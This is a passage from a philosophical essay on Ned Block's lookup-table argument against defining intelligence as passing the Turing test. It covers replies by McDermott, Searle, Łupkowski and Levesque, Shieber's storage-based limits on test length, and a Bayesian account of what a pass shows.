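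The machine also avoids the difficulty about perfect actors. A pretender has to follow a new proof to find the mistake in it, but the machine doesn't, because a programmer has already followed every proof that a judge could type within the hour and recorded the faulty line. An actor seems intelligent because he wants to, whereas the machine has no wants or other mental states, so Block says it isn't a perfect actor in the strict sense.

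Unlike a two-way radio, the machine doesn't need a clever person at the other end while the judge asks questions. Its programmers could have died centuries earlier. Block grants that it really has the capacity to reply sensibly. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simply an ability to converse therefore has to call the table of answers intelligent, at least for an hour, or say what else intelligence involves.

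Block says intelligence involves a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps the use of abstract principles for learning and solving problems. He admits he can't say much more. But he points out that if somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that gives a lookup table a score of log₂m / (mb), where m is the number of entries and b is the number of bits in each. A table with 1,024 entries of 100 bits scores 10/102,400, or about 0.0001, and larger tables score lower. A compact program with the same outputs would score much higher. This is only a definition, and someone who thought the table was intelligent could reject it. But it lets us calculate the difference between the table and a compact program, provided we can inspect their internal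 workings.

### Block's answers to his critics

Even if the table's intelligence belongs to its programmers, Block denies that the same is true of every machine. Engineers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however hard the parents worked to produce it. The table is different because someone thought of each reply for the exact conversation in which it appears.

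A critic could also accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. He replies, drawing on Putnam's work on natural-kind words, that something can have all the usual signs of a kind and still not belong to it. Another critic asks what he would say if human beings turned out to work like the table. Block compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and still believe that there is no God.

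A better objection is that the machine depends on the time limit, since no fixed table could pass a test of unlimited length. Block replies that people couldn't either, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The critic can answer that only things like death and boredom stop people, and that our ability to use language would otherwise continue indefinitely. Block is happy to accept this, because the critic is now appealing to mechanisms inside people and what those mechanisms would do if nothing interfered, which a behaviourist isn't entitled to do.

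The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an earlier version of the paper, proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had described avoiding such explosions as the task of intelligence. The full table fails this condition. But the condition concerns how a system produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. Block also doubts that it correctly separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. Some trimmed version of the table might meet the condition if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

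Block is less convincing about a different machine, which predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, because it would be calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy, but he admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. Someone who dismisses the table could easily hesitate to dismiss this machine, since its calculation, unlike the table, would include something corresponding to every event in your brain.

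### Is the machine only reciting?

Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the table isn't intelligent, but he thinks Block is wrong about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, because the machine only recites what others have told it. He thinks the example therefore supports a kind of behaviourism, and he cites Wittgenstein for the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

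We could plausibly tell that a machine is only repeating stored answers from knowing how it got them. When a teacher says that a pupil is only reciting, she means that he learnt the words by heart and is now repeating them. She isn't offering a theory about his brain, and anyone who watched him learn could confirm what she says. Similarly, someone who had watched the programmers enter every line of Aunt Bertha's conversation would know, without opening the machine, that it was repeating their lines.

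A judge who sees only the conversation is in a much worse position, because the replies are ones an intelligent aunt might give and nothing in them shows that the machine is reciting stored answers. Ben-Yami can keep his behaviourism by counting the machine's history as part of its behaviour, but this doesn't help a judge who has only the replies.

Reciting also may not be what makes the machine unintelligent. Block's accidental table gets all the right entries by chance, so it has no one's words to recite, yet it does the same simple matching. If it is unintelligent too, its processing seems to explain that better than its history does. Ben-Yami could answer that marks nobody meant aren't language. But that answer would depend on where the marks came from, which the judge can't learn from the conversation.

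### A table made from a mind

McDermott questions the conclusion Block and Ben-Yami share. He leaves consciousness aside and asks readers to accept that a computer program might model a person's mind well enough to have beliefs and intentions.

Suppose that such a program models Aunt Bertha. It stores what she knows, such as that her husband's name is Herb. It repeatedly reads the judge's remark, uses the store to work out a reply and updates the store. Programmers routinely use optimising compilers, which rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does. One method is to do calculations in advance wherever the compiler already knows the inputs. McDermott takes this method to an absurd extreme.

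He replaces the instruction to read the judge's remark with a separate branch for every remark that the judge could type. Because the remark is fixed within each branch, the compiler can work out Aunt Bertha's reaction beforehand and leave only an instruction to print her reply. The compiler then does the same for each later remark in every branch until it has covered the whole hour. The store of knowledge eventually disappears, because "Herb" is already written into every branch where the judge asks for her husband's name. The program has become a gigantic series of instructions to print one thing if the judge has typed another, which amounts to Block's table.

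McDermott considers turning a program into a lookup table through a series of mechanical steps that leave its behaviour unchanged. He asks at what point the program stops being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. If the original program had a mind, then we can't simply assume that the table lacks one. He thinks people go wrong by picturing a clerk who looks things up and judging the clerk instead of the whole table. The table's tree of possible states doesn't show that it lacks a mind either, because any program that runs for an hour without returning to an earlier state has such a tree, including programs that reason.

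The lack of a dividing line proves less than McDermott suggests. A man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference, and intelligence could fade in the same way. On the measure in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, for example, the score would fall gradually as the same replies took up more storage.

A more serious difficulty comes from another part of McDermott's own paper. He refuses to consider a table recorded by a crowd of actors, arguing that it would merely pass on the actors' thoughts after a delay. An actor who answers the judge live is obviously cheating, and so is a crowd of actors who prepare replies to every possible remark one, two or three steps ahead. McDermott finds no delay long enough for the replies to stop being the actors' own.

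But the compiler has to work out what Aunt Bertha would say in each branch, presumably by running the parts of the model that produce her replies. If running the model counts as thinking, the thinking happened during compilation, and the table is only a recording of Aunt Bertha, much as the other table is a recording of the actors.

McDermott does show that we learn little about how much intelligence went into a system from knowing that it works by lookup alone. The table might embody the best psychological theory anyone will ever write. But the intelligence that goes into making something needn't end up in the thing itself, just as a railway timetable can't think even though it takes a clever person to write one.

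### Searle's room

Some philosophers would reject McDermott's starting point because they deny that any program could have a mind. Searle (1980) argues for this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* with the thought experiment that Harnad accepted. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, answering in Chinese without understanding it. He follows rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back when people pass symbols in, and he identifies the symbols entirely by their shapes. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

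Searle's Chinese room looks very much like Block's machine, and writers often treat the two together. Łupkowski does, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the man in the room as using a lookup table. But Searle says that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing, so his argument is aimed at programs that learn and reason as much as at trivial ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says the argument is meant to show that digital computers can't understand language or think, now or in the future. Block makes no such claim, and he believes that some systems with a person inside manipulating symbols are intelligent.

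The best-known response is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, symbols and scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that nothing in the system does.

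Even though Searle doesn't understand Chinese, something that he carries out in his head might. Similarly, a modern laptop can simulate a 1980s computer, and the simulated computer can open files that the laptop's own software can't. Searle fairly objects that his critics can't assume that something in his head understands Chinese just because the answers are good, since whether good answers are enough is the question at issue. The argument more or less stops there, because the two sides have no agreed way to check.

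Block's conclusion doesn't depend on whether Searle or his critics are right. If Searle is right, no program understands anything, including the table. If his critics are right, a sufficiently complex program might understand Chinese, but the table is a much worse candidate because the rest of the system is only a list of sentences other people wrote.

### The test that Turing had in mind

Łupkowski objects that all these arguments are aimed at a test Turing never proposed, one in which passing defines intelligence. Turing declined to define thinking and said that whether machines can pass is "not the same as" whether they think. He suggested calling the successful ones "Grade A" machines to avoid begging the question. Łupkowski explains this with the psychologist D. O. Hebb's distinction between a person's inborn potential to learn, the ability they actually show, and their score on a particular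 test. Łupkowski thinks Turing was interested only in something like the score.

He is probably right that Turing wasn't offering a definition, although not everyone agrees about Turing's purpose. In a later chapter, reproduced in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block suggests that Turing hoped his test would replace a vague idea of intelligence with a precise one, as his earlier work had done for computation.

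Łupkowski's reading protects the test from the table objection, but if a pass means only that a machine is Grade A, it doesn't show whether the machine is intelligent. Block's argument also still matters even if Turing never held the view Block attacks. Block built the definition himself by repairing earlier ones, and he says that many people in AI found that kind of view attractive.

Łupkowski also doubts that a complete set of answers is possible, even in theory. He relies on a result he proved with Andrzej Wiśniewski about games in which the interrogator sets a condition with each question and the machine must answer correctly under that condition. The interrogator can play as many rounds as he likes, and the machine loses if it fails once. Some languages contain questions with infinitely many possible answers that no program could list. In such a language, every machine eventually loses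 to a persistent interrogator.

This doesn't apply to Block's machine, which faces a limited test and whose replies have to be sensible but need not be correct. Replying as Aunt Bertha, it can say that it has no idea. Łupkowski himself notes that a machine loses these games whether or not it thinks.

Copeland makes a better case for Turing in his introduction to Turing's paper. He takes Turing to be claiming only that, in the actual world, anything that plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks. The table would be a counterexample only in an imaginary world where someone could store and search it. The distinction between actual and imaginary worlds matters, though McDermott says he doesn't see why. A blood test can be a reliable sign of a disease even if a chemist can imagine a substance that would cause a false positive. That possibility is no reason for doctors to stop using the test,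 although it would be a mistake to define the disease as a positive result.

### Passing and being intelligent

Block accepts that his table might be physically impossible, since by his own rough estimate it would need more entries than the universe has particles. His argument requires only that the table can be coherently described, because a definition has to hold in every case that anyone can coherently describe. One such case of an unintelligent machine with the capacity to pass would therefore refute the definition.

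Passing a single test doesn't prove intelligence, since, as Block remarks, a system might pass by accident. The table is a stronger case because it doesn't need luck: it would pass every test of up to an hour, whatever the judge typed.

So neither passing a test nor having a lasting ability to pass it logically entails intelligence. A tester who infers that a machine is intelligent because it passed must also be assuming something about the world, such as that nobody could have written down all those answers beforehand.

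## How long must a test be to rule out stored answers?

Whether someone could have written down all the answers beforehand depends on how many answers they would need. Shieber concludes that less than a minute of free conversation is enough to rule out Block's table. He uses statistics to generalise from the questions a judge asked to those she could have asked, then physics to show that a table covering all of them would not fit in the universe.

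A machine that stored answers only to the questions it was going to be asked would be small, since doubling the number of questions would only double the storage. The table is enormous because it must also store answers to all the questions that the tester could ask but doesn't.

### From a sample to an ability

Shieber compares testing to throwing darts at random at a board that is black except for one red region. In a conversation test, the board is everything the judge could ask, and the red region is everything the system would answer sensibly. If three out of four darts land in the red, the region might still be fairly small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more than half the board.

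He counts a system as having a general capacity to converse if it would answer more than half of all possible questions sensibly. He doesn't require 100%, because people give odd replies too. The judge picks k questions at random and passes the system if it answers at least 75% of them well. A system that would answer only half of all questions well should get about k/2 wrong, so it passes only if it gets k/4 or fewer wrong. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count is likely to stray from its average, puts the chance of this at no more than

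e^(−μδ²/2)

where μ is the expected number of wrong answers and δ is the proportion by which the actual number falls short of it. Here μ = k/2 and δ = 1/2, so the bound is e^(−k/16).

For 100 questions this bound is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 questions it is about 1 in 10²⁷. For 300 questions it is e^(−300/16), or about 1 in 140 million, which would allow nearly sixty false positives among eight billion people. Shieber mistakenly gives this figure as 1 in 10¹⁰ and remarks that a test of the entire human population would produce no false positives. His remark is still correct, because the bound greatly overstates the chance of a false positive. By an exact calculation, a system that can answer half of all questions has a chance of roughly 1 in 10¹⁸ of scoring 75% on 300 of them.

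These figures are the chance that a poor system would pass. Shieber sometimes describes them as the chance that a system that passed is poor, which is a different quantity. If testers tested only poor systems, every pass would be a false positive, however small the bound.

The exact figures of 50% and 75% aren't important, provided people can reliably score higher than we demand. A smaller gap requires more questions. If we demanded 80% and could rely on people to score only 85%, a test with a pass mark halfway between would need forty times as many questions to give the same protection against false positives.

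The meaning of "at random" matters more. If the judge drew random strings of characters, nearly all of them would be gibberish, and a machine that always typed "Sorry, was that a typo?" would score close to 100%. So she has to draw from things people might actually say, and nobody has a list of those. Shieber answers that a real judge can do better than draw at random, because she can follow up on a weak reply. That seems right for a good judge, but it means the formula describes an idealised test rather than any that people have run.

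### Counting the entries

If the keyboard has 100 symbols and the judge's opening remark is 500 characters long, there are 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible opening remarks, and the table needs a reply to each. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any atom or particle. Each further remark of the same length multiplies the number of entries by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and ten exchanges require 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

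The programmers could save a lot of work by using one reply for all the gibberish. McDermott estimated that about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks of up to 500 characters would remain if the judge had to use mostly the 10,000 most common English words, with a few invented names and some punctuation. For fifty exchanges he prints a total of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, though his own figures give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. Either number is far too large for any machine to store.

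Shieber's method gives an even smaller number of remarks. He uses Claude Shannon's estimate that written English carries about one bit of information per character, so the next letter is on average about as hard to guess as a coin toss. By that measure, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, plausible remarks of 500 characters.

### The critical length

If each character from the judge doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, n characters require 2ⁿ entries. Suppose the machine can store S bits and, very generously, that each entry takes only one bit. The table stops fitting once n exceeds log₂S. Shieber calls this the critical Turing Test length.

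To find the largest possible S, he assumed that nothing can store a bit in a space less than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He put the volume of the universe at no more than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, which gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounded this up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 664, which he rounded to 670 characters, or 140 words. At 200 words a minute, 140 words take about forty seconds to say.

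In the same paper, Shieber lowers the total to about 10¹²⁰ bits, because work in quantum gravity suggests that surface area, not volume, limits how much information a region can hold. Another estimate, which leaves out gravity, is 10⁹⁰ bits. Even huge changes in these figures barely affect the required length of the test, because it depends on the logarithm of the storage.

| Storage available (bits) | Characters | Words | Time at 200 words a minute |
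|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰⁰ | 4,000 | 800 | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁰⁰ | 670 | 140 | 40 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰ | 400 | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10⁹⁰ | 300 | 60 | 18 seconds |

Shieber answers doubts about the physics in the top row. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much information as he assumed, a four-minute test would be long enough to rule out stored answers.

A machine can't get around the storage limit by storing only some of the answers. If it covers half of all conversations, it needs half as much storage, so the judge has to type one more character to rule it out. If it covers only one in a million, she has to type twenty more characters, or about four words, but such a machine would fail nearly every test anyway.

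These lengths count only the judge's side of the conversation, because a tree-shaped table needs just one reply to each of the judge's remarks. If the machine talks as much as the judge, a forty-second test takes eighty seconds. Typing is slower than talking, but the test would still be short, since a judge typing forty words a minute would need three and a half minutes for 140 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the time further by accounting for the speed of light. Using slightly different figures, he first calculated a limit of 36.6 seconds for a machine as large as the universe. But a signal would take billions of years to fetch an answer from the far side of such a machine. In a test of about 37 seconds, the machine could use only storage within about 37 light-seconds. A machine of that radius holds less, so it can last only about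 27.2 seconds, which reduces the useful radius again. Repeating the correction converges on 27.1 seconds, a limit that doesn't depend on the age or size of the universe. Applying the surface-area limit on storage lowers it to about 18 seconds.

These machines would still be larger than the Sun and packed as tightly as physics allows. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, Shieber gets 5.6 seconds, enough time for about nineteen words. He writes in his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…* that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That matches the figure for the mile-radius machine, while the longer figures come from the laws of physics alone.

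A tester who knows the program's size can rule out a lookup table without appealing to cosmology. The online essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a table needs an entry for every question it has answered, so it grows with the number of questions, whereas a program that works out its answers stays the same length. If a system answers more questions than a table of its size could hold, it isn't a table. By the essay's formula, a table that gives a thousand different answers to a thousand different questions needs at least 22,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes, which a modern computer can easily store. But if the questions are a random sample, the tester can also count the questions she didn't ask. For a program that fills a terabyte, Shieber's formula then gives a critical length of 43 characters, or about nine words.

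### Why the judge has to ask the questions herself

Shieber took the logic of his test from interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover questions that the prover can't predict, rather than checking a written argument as anyone can with an ordinary proof. The verifier accepts a small, known chance of error.

Suppose Peter claims that neither of two huge diagrams of dots and lines is a redrawing of the other. The diagrams are too complicated for Victoria to compare. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one, redraws it with all the dots moved around and asks Peter which one she started from. If the diagrams differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they are the same, the redrawing gives him no clue and he will be right half the time. Someone who was guessing would answer correctly in all twenty rounds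 of such a test about once in a million attempts.

Victoria has good reason to be convinced, but she can't convince a friend just by showing the record. She knew the right answers, so she could have written both sides herself or told Peter how the coin landed. Shieber makes the same point about transcripts of conversations. A reader can't tell whether the judge chose her questions freely or kept to topics that the programmers had prepared. Programmers call a performance limited to prepared topics a "cooked demo", and it can look very convincing to outsiders.

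A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that people also learn from scientific papers without repeating the experiments. Shieber agreed, but replied that readers can trust the papers because other scientists try to repeat the results and mistakes are discovered. Similarly, a transcript might reasonably persuade a reader who has independent grounds to trust the judge.

Shieber offers interactive proof as an analogy and doesn't claim to have proved a theorem about conversations. One important difference is that Victoria knows for certain whether Peter's answer is right, while a judge has only her own opinion about whether a reply is sensible.

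The short test lengths also depend on the questions being unpredictable, a condition that real tests easily break. If judges always chose from the same thousand remarks, three rounds would produce only a billion conversations, and a table of those would fit on an ordinary computer. Many benchmark makers publish their questions in advance, which makes the programmers' job even easier.

The judge must also be free to ask about anything. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque imagines a program that only repeats "I love the Yankees!" It might perfectly imitate a certain kind of baseball fan, but nobody would learn much from that.

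Finally, the machine must not be able to get help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, just as Jones played the two grandmasters against each other. The program stores almost nothing, so no calculation about storage can rule it out.

### What a smaller machine might be doing

Ruling out the table still leaves every method that needs less storage, but Levesque argues that for some tasks all of those methods are genuine. His example is a man in a room who has to add twenty ten-digit numbers without having learnt to add. A book listing the answer to every possible sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist. The man could instead use a short pamphlet that gives the sum of every pair of single digits, plus rules for working along the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that a man who memorises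 the pamphlet is really adding, and that with small changes to the rules he could add any list of numbers.

In an intermediate case, Levesque imagines a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, about 10²⁰ of them, which he thought was the limit of what people could build at the time. The man could use the device to add all twenty numbers by keeping a running total. Levesque counts this as adding too, since it is the method children learn at school but with ten billion "digits" instead of ten. But if the man only ever had to add two numbers and looked up the answer on the device, Levesque would say that he couldn't add.

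Most real programs probably mix lookup and calculation in a similar way. A simpler example, from a reader's discussion with the author under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, is a program that squares the last digit of a number. It works out the last digit, then looks up its square in a ten-row table. The program uses a table, but it also depends on the fact that the other digits don't matter.

Levesque then asks Searle why, if nobody can fake a sum of twenty numbers, anyone should think fluent Chinese is easier to fake. The comparison is fair for lookup. But because we know what adding is, Levesque can argue that any compact method of getting the right sums amounts to adding. Nobody has a similar account of conversation. Levesque also grants that the man with the pamphlet may never have heard of addition and need not know that the symbols stand for numbers. Searle could reply that he is in the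 same situation in the Chinese room. So Levesque's example supports the claim that succeeding by a compact method requires the ability, but it gives little support to the claim that it requires understanding.

In passages that McDermott quotes, Block had already suggested a smaller machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Aunt Bertha could get confused, for example, or chatter on regardless of what the judge typed, so many branches of the tree could share the same replies. Block admitted that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but he thought they might do so for long enough to imitate an ordinary person. Shieber's calculation doesn't exclude this machine, because it assumes that different remarks need separate entries.

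McDermott replied that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". He thought that anyone who added enough techniques to shrink the table to a size that could exist would be doing serious AI research, and that the result would no longer be obviously trivial. That is plausible, but it shows only that the resulting machine would be harder to dismiss than the table, not that it would be intelligent.

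Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a stronger version of this reply from critics of Searle. They say that to explain how a small, efficient program could pass the test, we would have to suppose that it had concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but doesn't endorse it. It is a claim about the best explanation of a pass, and it could turn out to be wrong if someone found a small, efficient program that passed in some other way.

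Such a method might be better imitation. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* treats the judge as weighing two hypotheses, "human" and "machine", throughout the conversation. Under certain assumptions, halving a language model's avoidable error in predicting text doubles the time it can avoid detection. A longer test would therefore catch a worse imitator, but the extra time needed to catch a better one measures how closely its text resembles a person's. We can't tell from the length of the test whether an imitator that good must also be intelligent.

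### Does the size of the table matter?

Many philosophers think these calculations miss the point. In February 2026, four researchers argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough lookup table could do the same tasks without being intelligent. He called the reply that the table would be larger than the universe "true but beside the point". The example was meant to show that giving good answers is different from being intelligent, and it does so whether or not anyone could build the table. That leaves open how large an unintelligent machine would have to be to give generally good answers. Maudlin thinks language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe.

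Maudlin is right that intelligence can't be defined as passing the test, and Shieber agrees, because he accepts that Block's machine is conceivable. Shieber also says he has not shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence. He has shown only that one objection to the test fails in practice.

But Maudlin's point about language models assumes that they aren't intelligent, which the *Nature* article disputes. The table of all possible conversations can't settle the disagreement in his favour, because a language model that fits in a data centre is too small to be such a table. Someone who thinks language models are intelligent could instead cite them as compact programs that succeed because they have the ability.

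Block and Shieber also disagree about whether the table is physically possible. Block suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside something the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit on information rules this out however finely matter divides. If the limit is correct, Block was wrong about our universe, but his argument against the definition doesn't depend on the table being physically possible.

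Aaronson raises a different worry. If a gigantic table and a compact program give the same replies, but only the program has a mind, then the program would seem to have a mind because it is small. Aaronson is reluctant to let size decide something so important.

The argument doesn't have to give size that role, though. If a woman carries a suitcase downstairs with one hand, it isn't full of gold bars. The suitcase's lightness rules out gold, but it isn't what makes the contents clothes. In the same way, a judge who knows roughly how much a machine can physically store, and who has talked to it freely for a few minutes, can learn something about how it works without opening it. This is Shieber's answer to Block, who had said that a behavioural test couldn't do this because whether a machine has memorised its replies is a fact about its insides.

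## How much should a passed test change our minds?

A few minutes of free conversation can rule out a table of stored answers, but other explanations of a pass survive, and a tester has to divide her confidence among them somehow. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities should change when new evidence comes in. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

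The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. If a dog barks at 90% of burglars and 10% of postmen, a bark has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a burglar. But if a thousand postmen come to the door for every burglar, the odds of a burglar before the bark, or prior odds, are 1 to 1,000, and the bark raises them only to 9 to 1,000. In a neighbourhood with more burglars per postman, the prior odds would be higher, but the same dog's bark would still have a likelihood ratio of 9.

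### Three explanations of one pass

Suppose a tester asks a system questions about unpublished short stories. Before the test, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is incapable and could pass only by luck, a 35% chance that it understands the stories, and a 5% chance that it is hollow, meaning that it reliably gives good answers without understanding the stories. Incapable systems pass 2% of the time, and the other two kinds each pass 95% of the time.

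The calculation is easiest to follow with 10,000 imaginary systems in those proportions.

| | Incapable | Understands | Hollow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 6,000 | 3,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Number that pass | 120 | 3,325 | 475 | 3,920 |
| Share of all passes | 3% | 85% | 12% | 100% |

After a pass, she should be about 85% confident that the system understands, up from 35%. Nearly all of this change comes from excluding incapable systems. The likelihood ratio between understanding and incapable is 95/2, or 47.5, which turns prior odds of 35 to 60 into nearly 28 to 1. The ratio between understanding and hollow is 95/95, or 1, so the odds between them stay at 7 to 1.

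Even so, the probability that the system is hollow has more than doubled, from 5% to 12%. The pass shifted the confidence she had placed in "incapable" to the two surviving hypotheses in the ratio of 7 to 1. A sceptic can therefore truthfully say that the pass made a trick more likely, and an enthusiast that it made understanding more likely, but it did not favour either over the other.

Repeating the test doesn't help much. A second pass on fresh questions cuts the probability of "incapable" to less than 0.1% and raises "understands" to 87.4%, but further passes can't raise it above 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. To raise it further, the tester needs a test that fewer hollow systems can pass. If only half of them could pass it, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raise the odds to about 13 to 1. No behavioural test can do this against a perfect deceiver, which by definition passes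 as often as a system that understands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Turing's test as probabilistic, so that a given level of success should raise our confidence by a definite amount. Turing never said how much. The amount would depend on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the human competitor, and the number of sessions. Judges could also give probabilities, such as 75% that A is the machine, instead of bare verdicts.

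The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that enough long sessions would answer Selmer Bringsjord's objection that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck. They would not rule out a machine that can pass reliably without being intelligent.

### What can inform the priors?

Since a pass doesn't change the 7 to 1, the tester's conclusion depends heavily on why she chose those odds. Suppose a colleague also gives "incapable" 60%, but gives "hollow" 35% and "understands" only 5%. After the same pass, he is 85% confident that the system is hollow. Their disagreement about whether the system understands has grown from 30 percentage points to more than 70, although they agree about every likelihood and neither has miscalculated. Something similar may be happening in the 2026 dispute over human-level AI.

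Testers can base their prior partly on evidence, because they often know something about how hard each kind of system is to build. When Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing automaton in 1770, nobody knew how to make a machine that played chess. Spectators therefore had good reason to suspect a hidden human player, and there was one. Someone who loses to a chess program on a phone today has no reason to suspect this, because ordinary phones can now run programs that play chess well.

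The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a different kind of trick, in which a person carries out by hand a program that passes the Turing test, would be too difficult. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he estimated that the program would fill more than 100 million books. To keep up with a human memory, the person would have to take every book off the shelf, glance through it and put it back within 100 seconds. Tipler calculated that this would require the output of 300 million large nuclear power plants.

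His figure rules out the man with the books, but not a computer running the same program, because the computer doesn't have to handle books. A tester can lower her probability that a system is "hollow" each time she rules out a known trick, but she still has to leave some probability for tricks nobody has thought of.

How developers made a system is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose developers trained 80% of hollow systems specifically for this test, but only 20% of systems that understand. If the tester learns that this system had such training, she should divide the odds by four, from 7 to 1 to 1.75 to 1. Nobody has measured these percentages, so a real tester would have to estimate them. But the direction seems right, because people who reward a system only for passing will keep any trick that works, even one that makes no sense as a way to build a mind, such as Eugene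 Goostman's schoolboy character.

### Thinking as the best explanation

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that passing the Turing test is good inductive evidence of thinking, but not proof. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), he still defended it as an inductive test and denied that it defines thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts this view with behaviourism and with a response-dependence view, on which whether a machine thinks depends on how we react to it during the test. Unlike both, Moor's view treats thinking as distinct from the performance, which is only evidence of it.

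Shieber asks what kind of induction Moor is using. A sample of sensible replies shows only that the machine can converse. To infer from this ability that the machine thinks, Moor needs abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A thinking machine would pass the test and this machine has passed, so we conclude that it thinks because that best explains the result.

Concluding that something is intelligent only because it passed a test that an intelligent agent would pass is a fallacy. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed the street. Inferring rain is reasonable only if rain explains the wet street better than the alternatives do.

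Douglas Stalker replied to Moor in 1978 that a computer's success was better explained by its physical structure, program and surroundings than by thought. He accepted that thinking might be the right explanation for what people do, but believed that computers were different enough to need another.

Moor answered that the two explanations can both be correct. We can explain the same performance in terms of circuits, instructions or thoughts, and the explanation in terms of thoughts may be much easier to follow than a list of thousands of instructions.

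Moor is right that explaining a pass by the computer's structure and program, as Stalker does, doesn't rule out explaining it by understanding. A physiologist could trace the nerve signals that moved a woman's hand to a light switch, and it would still be true that she turned on the light because she wanted to read. Stalker's explanation applies to every computer that passes, whether it understands or is hollow, so it doesn't favour either hypothesis.

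But Moor's answer doesn't establish that the machine thinks. It is also convenient to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, and hardly anyone believes that it does. The explanations that do compete with thinking are those on which the machine passes without thinking. Shieber finds it hard to see how anyone could weigh "the machine is intelligent" against "the machine is looking up its replies" without begging the question. He seems too pessimistic, because his own storage calculation gives an independent reason to reject the lookup explanation. To reject other ways of passing without thinking, we would need to know enough about them to make a similar argument.

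Shieber also points out that the best explanation may still be wrong, and that abduction won't persuade people who believe, like Searle, that they have an argument from first principles against machine intelligence. In terms of Bayes' rule, someone who is certain that no machine can think starts with a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. More test results can't change that person's mind, so it is more useful to discuss whether the argument works.

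### How we judge other people

Turing and Harnad both argued that we judge our friends' minds by how they behave, so it is fair to judge machines the same way.

That argument leaves out the priors. I know that I understand stories, and my friend has a brain like mine, grew up as I did and learnt to talk in much the same way. So I start with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance that she is hollow, and a good conversation with her doesn't have to reduce it. The tester in the example started with a 5% chance that her machine was hollow, and the pass raised it to 12%. Someone can therefore hear the same conversation from a friend and from a machine and draw different conclusions without applying a double standard.

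My own case is a sample of one, which is a fair reason to distrust any exact figure such as one in a million. But the argument also relies on shared causes. Whatever in evolution and childhood enabled me to understand stories very probably shaped my friend too.

Shared biology can't be the only thing that matters, though. Most people would probably agree with Block that his Martians are intelligent, even though their minds work very differently from ours. One reason to trust the Martians' behaviour is that they presumably developed their own science and films before they met us, so they can't have copied them from people. A language model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, so we would expect it to sound human whether or not it understands anything. Sounding human is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in its case, although this doesn't show that it lacks understanding.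 Solving a problem unlike any in its training text would be better evidence.

### Would the test have exposed the error?

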